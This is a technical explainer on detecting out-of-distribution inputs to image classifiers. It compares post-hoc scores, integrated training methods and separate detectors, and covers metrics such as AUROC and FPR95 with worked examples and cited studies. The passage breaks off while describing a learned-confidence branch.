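# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs inside a classifier or with a separate model

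## The problem and the three places to put a detector

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, returns a digit when given a letter or a photograph of a dog. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting such inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over. A detector can compute a score from the trained classifier, be built into the classifier's training, or run beside the classifier as a second model. Most of the research uses images, though the same problem arises with text and speech.

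### Why a classifier always names a known class

A neural network that distinguishes K classes computes K raw scores, called logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they also don't reflect how well the input fits any class in absolute terms. Logits of 11, 7 and 6 give the first class a probability of about 98%, and so do logits of 1, −3 and −4, which are each ten lower. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score that shows which known class fits best, but not whether any of them fits.

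The exponential makes this worse, since it turns a modest lead in the logits into a much larger lead in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. As almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network eventually behaves as a single linear function plus a constant, so the gaps between the logits keep growing and the top probability tends to 100%. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights. It does not apply directly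 to images, whose pixel values have an upper limit, so the evidence for images has to come from experiments.

Plankton monitoring is a good example. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ten of 20 categories of Baltic Sea images and held back the rest. The classifier was a linear layer on top of DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder whose weights they did not change. It correctly identified 96.6% of the known plankton. On images from the ten held-back categories, its average confidence was 71%, and its confidence was above 90% for 28% of the images. That share was 50% and 39% on two other plankton collections. The mistakes were systematic. The classifier labelled most bivalves as gastropods and many stray fibres as copepods, so its gastropod count would go up whenever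 bivalves drifted past the camera.

A stronger network does not obviously help detect unknown inputs. When Chen, Xiao and Fang replaced an older encoder, ResNet-50, with DINOv2 on photographs of aircraft variants, the share of known aircraft that the system both accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among the unknown aircraft to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence, the share that the system accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. Part of that second rise may come from the thresholds, since the old system rejected or misnamed nine in ten known aircraft and was hardly usable, but 87% is still a bad result for a system with modern features.

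### Which inputs count as OOD

An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind the classifier was trained on and belongs to one of its known classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, which in most of this research means it belongs to none of the known classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, a picture of an apple is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, formally defines a distribution as OOD if, roughly, nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has practically none. The definition covers inputs together with their labels, so a new class is OOD however much its inputs look like those of a known class.

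How closely an out-of-distribution (OOD) input resembles the known classes matters a great deal in practice. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble them, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other kinds of object as near-OOD, and house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. They could not separate the two by meaning for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are very diverse, so they labelled the datasets on which detectors did poorly as near-OOD. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it makes near-OOD inputs on ImageNet harder to detect by definition.

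Inputs from a known class can also look different from the training examples. A blurry photograph of a dog is unlike the sharp ones in the training set, but "dog" is still the right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore count it as in-distribution, so by their definition a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Usage varies, however, and Hendrycks and Gimpel produced some of their OOD examples by applying realistic distortions to ordinary inputs. A detector that flags distortion well may flag new classes poorly, so results from one kind of test do not transfer to the other.

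### Three designs and their borders

Almost every detector computes a single number for each input and compares it to a threshold to decide whether to accept or reject the input. The designs differ in where the number comes from.

A post-hoc score is a number computed from a trained classifier's outputs or features, which are the activations just before the final classification layer. The simplest example is the largest softmax probability. An integrated detector is learned by the network while it learns to classify, for example because the training also rewards low confidence on outlier data, meaning examples from outside the known classes. A separate detector is a second model with its own weights, trained or chosen for detection.

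| Design | Do the classifier's weights change for the sake of detection? | Does a second network run? | Does it need outlier data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc score | No | No | No |
| Integrated detector | Yes | No | Some methods do |
| Separate detector | No | Yes | Some methods do |

The "no" in the top right corner does not always hold in practice. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) defines post-hoc detection strictly, with no retraining and no OOD examples even for calibration. But many scores have settings to choose, and Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers chose them using the same OOD images as the final test. Scores tuned this way use outlier data, even if they are labeled post-hoc.

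Most methods fall clearly into one row. The ones that don't are worth settling early, because authors file them differently.

The most important is the nearest-neighbour detector, which stores the classifier's features for the training images and measures the distance from each new image's features to the closest stored ones. A large distance suggests an OOD input. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, group nearest-neighbour detection with dedicated outlier detectors, which they count as a second model. Zhang and colleagues list the version that uses classifier features as post-hoc, and so does *SABRE* (2026). Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, also call it post-hoc, but put it in a subgroup of methods that must first collect statistics from the training data. By the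 three questions, it is a post-hoc score because the classifier's weights don't change, no second network runs, and it needs no outlier data. It does add a store of features and a search through them.

Whether a distance-based detector is post-hoc or separate depends on which network supplies the features. In the plankton study, DINOv2 was the classifier's own encoder, so a distance measured in its features is post-hoc. If a laboratory ran DINOv2 alongside an older plankton classifier only to measure distances, the same calculation would be a separate detector, and the laboratory would have to run a second network.

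Some classifiers are specially trained for detection but still use a plain softmax score as the detector. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich fine-tuned a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it saw outlier data, then used the largest softmax probability as the score. This design is integrated, even though the formula is post-hoc, because the weights were changed to improve detection. Gupta and colleagues also count AugMix, a form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), as a training-time detection method. But if a team adopts augmentation to improve accuracy and only later adds a score, the score is post-hoc because detection played no part in the training.

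Other surveys divide the methods differently. *DAVIS* (2026) groups them into post-hoc methods, changes to training, and generative models that estimate how probable an input is under the training data. The last group covers only one kind of separate detector. The division closest to the one above comes from the older literature on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes a rejector that sees only the input, a rejector that also uses the classifier's output or internal properties, and a single model that both predicts and rejects. The first kind usually filters inputs before they reach the classifier, so the classifier never runs on a rejected input.

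People who favour integration mostly argue that it is simpler. Cook and colleagues object that a separate pipeline requires training two models, which makes the whole system more complex. They say their own method, which builds detection into the classifier's layers, has the advantage of "only needing to train and run one model at test ...". The argument for separation is that it leaves an existing classifier unchanged. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a separate rejector works with any type of predictor, and a team can train it independently and add it to a model already in use. A post-hoc score also leaves the classifier unchanged, and *SABRE* justifies using one because it avoids the cost and instability of retraining.

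### Measuring detection

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a more "in-distribution" score than a random OOD input. Guessing yields 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Using the largest softmax probability as the score, the digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise reached an AUROC of 90% against that same noise, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. Post-hoc scores work because confidence can rank inputs decently even when its values are badly wrong.

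FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes one particular threshold. Set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts as well, and lower is better. ID accuracy, finally, is the share of ID test inputs that the classifier names correctly before the detector rejects any. (The aircraft figures above used a stricter count, correct and also accepted.)

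The definition of FPR95 just given treats ID inputs as positive, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is instead the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also describes FPR95 as a rate of ID inputs flagged by mistake. *OpenOOD* switched from treating ID as positive in its first version (2022) to treating OOD as positive in version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD as positive but sets its threshold by 95% of the ID data.

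AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD inputs are treated as the positive class, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, but FPR95 is not. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports an FPR95 of 51.7% with ID as positive and 30.8% with OOD as positive for the same ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Comparing FPR95 figures from two papers therefore requires first checking that both use the same positive class.

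AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but that frequency matters a great deal to someone running a detector. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 20%.

- Of the 100 OOD inputs, the detector wrongly accepts 20 and catches 80.
- Of the 9,900 ID inputs, it wrongly rejects 5%, which makes 495 false alarms.
- Of the 575 alarms in total, 80 are correct, or about 14%.

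So six in seven alarms are false, even though the detector's FPR95 looks respectable. A better detector would barely change this. With an FPR95 of zero it would catch all 100 OOD inputs, but the threshold alone determines the number of false alarms, so there would still be 495 and only 17% of alarms would be correct. To get fewer false alarms, the operator has to accept more ID inputs. Accepting 99% of them cuts false alarms to 99 but lets more OOD inputs through, and how many more can't be worked out from FPR95.

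On a test set that is half ID and half OOD, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for using equal shares, which they consider unrealistic. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs, still a much higher share of OOD inputs than in the example. If the 20% false-positive rate had come from a paper that treats OOD as the positive class, the detector in the example would catch 95 OOD inputs and raise 1,980 false alarms, so under 5% of its alarms would be correct.

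The 5% false-alarm rate can change after deployment. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different known classes, so the overall rate changes when the mix of classes changes. In the example above, a rise of one percentage point adds 99 false alarms, which is more than the number of OOD inputs the detector catches.

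## Starting with a score on the finished classifier

A post-hoc score is the first thing to try, since the classifier already exists. Retraining the classifier or adding a second network is worthwhile only if the result beats the best post-hoc score on the same classifier. Many comparisons use only the largest softmax probability as the post-hoc score, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls "nontrivial to surpass". Some other scores are stronger, though, and the best one varies by classifier.

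Every formula below gives higher values to inputs that look more in-distribution.

### Scores from the logits

In symbols, the maximum softmax probability is:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A low value can mean that the input is unfamiliar, or that it is an ordinary ID input that lies between two known classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to find a classifier's mistakes on ID images, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. A score that is low in both cases is useful for catching errors of every kind, but an OOD detector that relies on it also wrongly rejects difficult ID images.

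The nuisance grows with the number of classes. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so a classifier often splits its probability among several of them even when the picture is perfectly familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skip the softmax and use the largest logit:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

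Using the maximum logit made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (0.14 points of AUROC), but it gained about ten points on Places365, which has 365 types of scene. It also suits classifiers that can give one picture several labels, since they have no softmax.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrow the name from physics, where low energy goes with likely states. The score is the negative of the energy:

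$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The largest logit dominates this sum. The energy score is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The two scores therefore usually rank inputs in much the same way. The softmax score can rank them quite differently, and a little algebra shows why:

$$\log S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = S_{\text{logit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

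Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, and the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common.

Take a classifier with three classes, dog, cat and truck, and two inputs:

| Input | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | Softmax | Largest logit | Energy score | Softmax at temperature 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, −11 | 73.1% | 6 | 6.31 | 33.53% |
| B | 4, −2, −2 | 99.5% | 4 | 4.00 | 33.47% |

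B looks much safer than A by the softmax score, but A looks safer by the energy score. The softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits, and A has a close runner-up while B has none. The energy score depends on how high the logits are, and the evidence for "dog" is stronger in A. If A is a dog that looks a bit like a cat and B is some unknown object, the energy score ranks them correctly. But A could also be a fox, which resembles both dogs and cats, and in that case the softmax score would be more useful.

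In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number received softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, which are too close for any practical threshold to separate. The two images' energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy has a theoretical advantage, because training lowers the energy of ID inputs and so aligns energy with how probable an input is. This argument is weaker than it looks, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits shifts its energy by that constant but leaves the usual training loss unchanged. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine the energy of any input, and whether energy separates ID from OOD inputs has to be tested by experiment.

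*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) offers some evidence on why it often does. The paper finds that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits, but that OOD inputs have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values elsewhere. If the averages are similar, a high maximum mostly reflects a big lead over the other classes. The paper's score measures that lead directly, as the average gap between the top logit and the rest. In the table, the average gap is 9 for A and 6 for B.

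### ODIN's temperature and input perturbation

ODIN, the method of *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It first divides every logit by a temperature T:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1,000 all the probabilities are nearly equal, as the last column of the table shows, and they are useless as confidences. The order of the two inputs has nevertheless flipped, so that A now ranks above B. For large T the score is approximately an increasing function of

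$$U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}$$

where $U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ is the average of the squared gaps. ID images tend to have larger values of both. The first helps detection and the second hurts it, and raising T removes the second. The dog in the table is a case in point: its logits are spread widely because a dog resembles a cat and doesn't resemble a truck. In the ODIN experiments the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

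The second step changes the image. ODIN moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

This is the reverse of a common attack on classifiers, which changes pixels to lower the probability of the right class. For small ε, the log of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same starting score, so their scores rise more and the gap between the two groups widens. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse. The altered image is only for detection, and the classifier still labels the original.

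ODIN has two settings, temperature and ε. In the original experiments, the researchers chose them by trying ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this produces a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark, and modifies the search so that it needs no OOD images, which is the only option for an operator who doesn't know what kind of unknown input to expect.

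### Distances between features

The final layer compresses the features into K logits. In a network with 512 features and ten classes, the features can change in many ways without changing any logit, and no logit-based score can detect such a change. Distance-based scores avoid this by comparing an input's feature vector h(x) with those of the training images.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

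$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \max_c \; -\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Suppose their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. An input two units from the mean in the first direction has a rescaled squared distance of 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. An input two units from the mean in the second direction has the same Euclidean distance, but its rescaled squared distance is 4/0.25 = 16.

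The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues motivate this by noting that such clouds would lead exactly to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can work well on features of almost any shape, so its success doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also checked the assumption more directly by assigning test images to the nearest class by this distance, and accuracy matched that of the softmax.

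They then added two refinements, an input perturbation like ODIN's and a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the refinements cut the FPR95 (counting ID as positive) from 45% to under 4%, so most of the gain came from the parts that need tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which uses separate outliers for tuning and testing, the multi-layer version did worse than the single-layer one on every ID dataset.

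The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

Here $h_{(k)}$ is the k-th closest feature vector among the stored training images. A class called "boat" might form two clumps in feature space, one of yachts and one of container ships, with its mean in the empty space between. An input near that mean would get an excellent Mahalanobis score even though it resembled no boat in the training set and its nearest neighbours were far away. The value of k needs tuning, because with k = 1 a single mislabelled or unusual training image is enough to make an odd input look normal.

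*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) stores much less. It averages the features of each class at several layers and scales each average to length one to make a prototype. To score an input, it takes the largest cosine similarity between the input's features and any prototype at each layer, then averages over the layers. Its experiments weight the layers equally, which avoids the fitting step that Lee and colleagues needed.

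### Clipping and pruning activations

ReAct and ASH alter the features and then let the classifier's own final layer compute new logits from them, usually followed by the energy score. ReAct clips each activation at a ceiling c, and ASH in its basic form sets activations below some cut-off t to zero:

$$\text{ReAct: } \tilde{h}_i = \min(h_i, c) \qquad\qquad \text{ASH: } \tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } h_i \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

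Some versions of ASH also scale up the activations that remain.

ReAct caps activations because OOD inputs sometimes produce a few very large ones, which inflate the logits. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four features. An ID input with features 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets a logit of 8. An OOD input with features 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 8 gets 9.5, so it appears more in-distribution than the ID input. Capping each feature at 2 leaves the first logit at 8 and lowers the second to 3.5.

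Pruning helps when an OOD input activates many features weakly. For example, if twenty features activate at 0.5 each, for a total of 10, a ceiling of 2 would change nothing, but a cut-off of 1 would remove all of these activations. The same cut-off would leave the spike of 8 in the previous example untouched.

The better choice therefore depends on the OOD inputs. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion more formally in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume a distribution for the OOD features and derive the reshaping that best separates them from ID features. Clipping corresponds to stronger regularization, which is needed for noisier OOD data, and pruning corresponds to OOD features with heavier tails. The theory explains why neither rule is best everywhere. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, both were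 strong on ImageNet and weaker on CIFAR. But an operator can't use the theory to choose between them without some idea of what the unknown inputs will look like.

### Older outlier algorithms on features or outputs

Statisticians and data miners had outlier detectors long before deep networks. Most were designed for tables of numbers and do badly on raw pixels, but a classifier turns each image into a short list of numbers, and any of these algorithms can take that list as its input:

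- Local outlier factor compares how densely other points surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. A point in a much sparser spot than its neighbours is an outlier.
- Angle-based detection looks at the angles between the lines from one point to pairs of other points. From inside a cloud the others lie in all directions, so the angles vary a lot. From far outside, the whole cloud lies in roughly one direction and the angles vary little.
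- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary that encloses most of the training points and flags whatever falls outside.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random, again and again, until each point is alone. Outliers need fewer splits.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2022, first version 2021), Diers and Pigorsch fine-tuned image classifiers on five ID datasets. They fitted an isolation forest to each classifier's softmax probabilities for held-out ID images, then tested it on six OOD datasets per classifier. Averaged over all the tests, the forest's AUROC was 85%, the same as that of the maximum softmax probability.

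The results varied widely between datasets. On a dataset of 196 car models, which the classifier often confused, the forest reached 78% against 66% for the softmax score. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 71% against 86%. The car result suggests that the full list of probabilities can contain useful information when the highest one is unreliable. But a forest fitted to softmax outputs can't recover information that the softmax removes, such as the overall level of the logits.

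Diers and Pigorsch also trained a supervised model, gradient boosting, to tell the softmax outputs of ID images from those of food photographs. Its average AUROC was 92%, the best in the study. But the method needs outlier data, so a fair comparison would be with other methods that also use it.

These algorithms have had mixed results in other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues ran two of them on a multi-label classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs. Local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 68% and isolation forest 46%, slightly worse than guessing, while the maximum logit reached 91%. One-class SVMs have done better with features from several depths of a network. Gul and colleagues found that one such method, ESOOD, averaged 92.7% on a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 90.8% for softmax. ESOOD requires training and storing a separate SVM for each layer it uses.

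### Choosing a score and setting the threshold

A sensible shortlist for a finished classifier includes the maximum softmax probability, the energy score or maximum logit, one distance-based score, and one clipping or pruning method. These rely on different properties of the network, so they are unlikely to all fail on the same easy case. The softmax, maximum-logit and energy scores require no tuning, so an operator with no outlier images can use them as they are.

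The others need validation outliers, which must not share any class with the outliers in the final test. Otherwise the settings will be tuned to the test and the result will be inflated. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tune on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and keep the setting with the best AUROC. The test excludes those 20 classes but includes others from Tiny ImageNet, so the tuning outliers still come from the same source as some test outliers and resemble them in style. It would be safer to also take the two sets of outliers from different sources.

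Setting the threshold requires only ID images, but the classifier should not have trained on them, because a network usually scores its own training images higher than new ones. A threshold at about the 50th-lowest score among 1,000 held-out images should accept about 95% of ID inputs. The rate on new images will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of that target. With only 100 held-out images, the margin is about four points, so a planned false-alarm rate of 5% could easily turn out to be 1% or 9%.

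Each combination of classifier and score needs its own threshold. Diers and Pigorsch set theirs in this way for the maximum softmax probability and got 0.74 for their CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.21 for their CIFAR-100 classifier. Rejecting anything below 50% confidence would have been too lenient for the first and would have rejected many in-distribution images with the second. The procedure doesn't estimate how many OOD inputs will be accepted. Only the test outliers can be used to estimate that, and they should be used once, after everything else is fixed.

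### Why the best score differs between networks

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (first posted in 2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared about twenty post-hoc scores on two kinds of network. One was VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch. The other, fine-tuned from a large pretrained model, was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The ID datasets had between ten and 200 classes. They grouped the OOD datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the ID data in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions.

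They measured the rate of failures among accepted inputs across all thresholds. They left out in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong, so that flagging ordinary mistakes could not improve a score's result. For each setting, they then identified which scores were statistically tied for best.

On the convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores for near-OOD inputs. For more distant inputs, scores based on geometry did best, such as the similarity to a class's typical features or the distance to the boundary between classes. On the transformer, the leaders at every distance were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and a reconstruction error, which measures how badly the main patterns of variation in the training features reproduce a new feature vector. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier, however, GradNorm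 was barely better than chance.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned features largely determine which score works. They explain this using neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to converge late in training towards a single point aligned with that class's weights in the final layer. The convolutional network came close to this on several datasets, so distance from a class's typical point helped identify unknown inputs. The fine-tuned transformer kept more of the structure from its pretraining. Its class means were less well aligned with the final layer, and similarity to them was less informative.

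The explanation fits the measurements, but the convolutional network was trained from scratch while the transformer started from a pretrained model, so the results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. The researchers also tested only two backbones and did not fully check whether the pretraining data contained some of the supposedly unknown categories. Whatever the cause, a team that replaces its encoder should select the score and threshold again, because the score that worked best on the old features may work poorly on the new ones.

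## Training detection into the classifier without outlier data

If the learned features largely determine which score works, a team can try to train features that suit detection. Using only ID images saves the team from collecting outliers and guessing which kinds will turn up. But every training image then belongs to a known class, so the network gets no examples of what it should reject. Some methods use the classifier's own mistakes instead, and some make artificial outliers from ID images. Others change only how the last layers work, on the assumption that unknown inputs will then land away from the known classes.

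### Null space analysis

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If W has more columns than rows, some directions of the input vanish in the multiplication. These directions make up the null space of W:

$$\mathcal{N}(W) = \{\, z : Wz = 0 \,\}$$

Adding a null-space vector z to an input x leaves the output unchanged, because W(x + z) = Wx. Most classifiers have several layers that shrink their input, so they have several null spaces. Cook and colleagues added noise from a null space to an ordinary picture, and the network could not distinguish the heavily corrupted result from the original.

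Their method, null space analysis (NuSA), measures how much of an input survives the multiplication. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of x that affects the output, and the score is the length of that part divided by the length of x:

$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert P x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad P = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W$$

The ratio lies between 0 and 1. Take a layer that ignores the third number of its input:

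$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) both produce the output (3, 4).

- (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and loses nothing, so its ratio is 5/5 = 1.
- (3, 4, 12) has length 13, of which only 5 survives, so its ratio is 5/13, or about 0.38.

The ratio can separate these two inputs, which no score computed from the outputs can do. But it can't flag an unusual input that lies entirely in directions that W uses. For example, the input (0, −50, 0) also has a ratio of 1, however strange its output may be.

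To build this into training, Cook and colleagues add the ratios of all the fully connected layers to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \frac{\lVert P_l\, x_l \rVert}{\lVert x_l \rVert}$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to layer l, and λ sets the weight of the new term. At test time the network computes the ratio alongside its normal output, and an input counts as an outlier if the ratio is at or below a threshold.

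The printed loss and the test rule contradict each other. The new term shrinks when the ratios shrink, so minimizing the loss pushes the ratios of training images down, towards the values that the test rule rejects. In the example, it would make familiar inputs look more like (3, 4, 12). The paper's explanation is no clearer, since it describes pushing training data into the null space and then flagging inputs with a large null-space component.

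The most likely explanation is a sign error, which a minus sign in front of λ would fix. *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks* (Cook, Khoury and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to sonar and describes minimising the information in the null space. That means high ratios on training data, which agrees with the test rule. The abstract of Cook's dissertation, *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections* (2025), mentions only "computing and controlling the magnitude" of the projections, which fits either sign. A verbal description is weaker evidence than a corrected formula, so anyone implementing NuSA should check that the average ratio on ID images rises during training.

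### What the null space experiment found

Cook and colleagues tested NuSA on CIFAR-10, treating some of the ten classes as known and the rest as unknown. They first trained a large convolutional network, WideResNet, and removed its output layer. They then fed the network's features to a small classifier with 64 inputs, a hidden layer of 32 units and one output for each known class. They trained this classifier with the NuSA term (λ = 0.1) and without it. Average accuracy was almost the same, with differences well within the variation between runs.

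The detection experiments focused on the 252 ways of choosing five known classes out of ten. On average, NuSA did better than several dedicated outlier algorithms but worse than angle-based detection, nearest neighbours and local outlier factor. In one split, where the known classes were airplanes, birds, dogs, horses and trucks, NuSA's average scores for known and unknown images seemed further apart than those of the other methods. But the scores within each group varied so much that the groups still overlapped.

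This set-up makes all the methods look better than they should, because WideResNet had been trained on all ten classes and the "unknown" classes were new only to the small network on top. WideResNet's features already separated cats from dogs, for example, even when cats were treated as unknown. This probably helped the neighbour-based methods most, since each unknown class would tend to form its own cluster away from the known ones. The methods might have ranked differently if the features had been trained without the unknown classes.

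A bigger gap is that Cook and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the new term, but not detection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the special training helped detection. NuSA needs only one model, but nearest neighbours can also work with one by using the classifier's own features. The neighbour search could be slower, but Cook and colleagues did not measure running time.

Later work suggests that the ratio is useful as a post-hoc score, without any special training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, computed it on the final layer of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, after shifting the features to allow for the constants that the layer adds to its outputs. On photographs of textures it reached an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the scores they computed from logits or probabilities. It did less well on photographs of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues explain that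 fine distinctions between species depend on which class an input resembles, and the ratio ignores this.

They got better results on both datasets by replacing the directions that W uses with the directions in which the training features vary most. Their final score, ViM, combines the part of the feature vector outside those directions, $h^{\perp}$, with the energy score:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \alpha \lVert h^{\perp}(x) \rVert$$

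The constant α puts the two parts on a similar scale. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of directions but returns to a ratio, dividing the length of the feature vector's part along those directions by the length of the whole vector. Neither score requires retraining, which weakens the case for putting the null space into the training loss.

### A branch that learns from the classifier's mistakes

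DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a second output to the classifier, a number c between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the classifier is to be right. Datasets don't have confidence labels, so the network has to learn c indirectly. DeVries and Taylor compare the training to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one.

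During training, a low c moves the predicted probabilities towards the correct answer:

$$p'_k = c\, p_k + (1-c)\, y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss rewards a good adjusted prediction but charges for a low c:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p'_{\text{correct}} - \lambda \log c$$

Suppose λ is 0.5. The table shows the loss for a difficult image, whose correct class gets a probability of 20%, and an easy one, whose correct class gets 95%.

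| Confidence c | Loss on the difficult image | Loss on the easy image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

Any hint increases the total loss on the easy image. On the difficult image, a moderate hint reduces the loss, which is lowest when c is about 0.42. With this λ, c = 1 is best whenever the correct class already has a probability above two thirds. The branch has no access to the correct label when it computes c, so it has to learn which features tend to go with mistakes.

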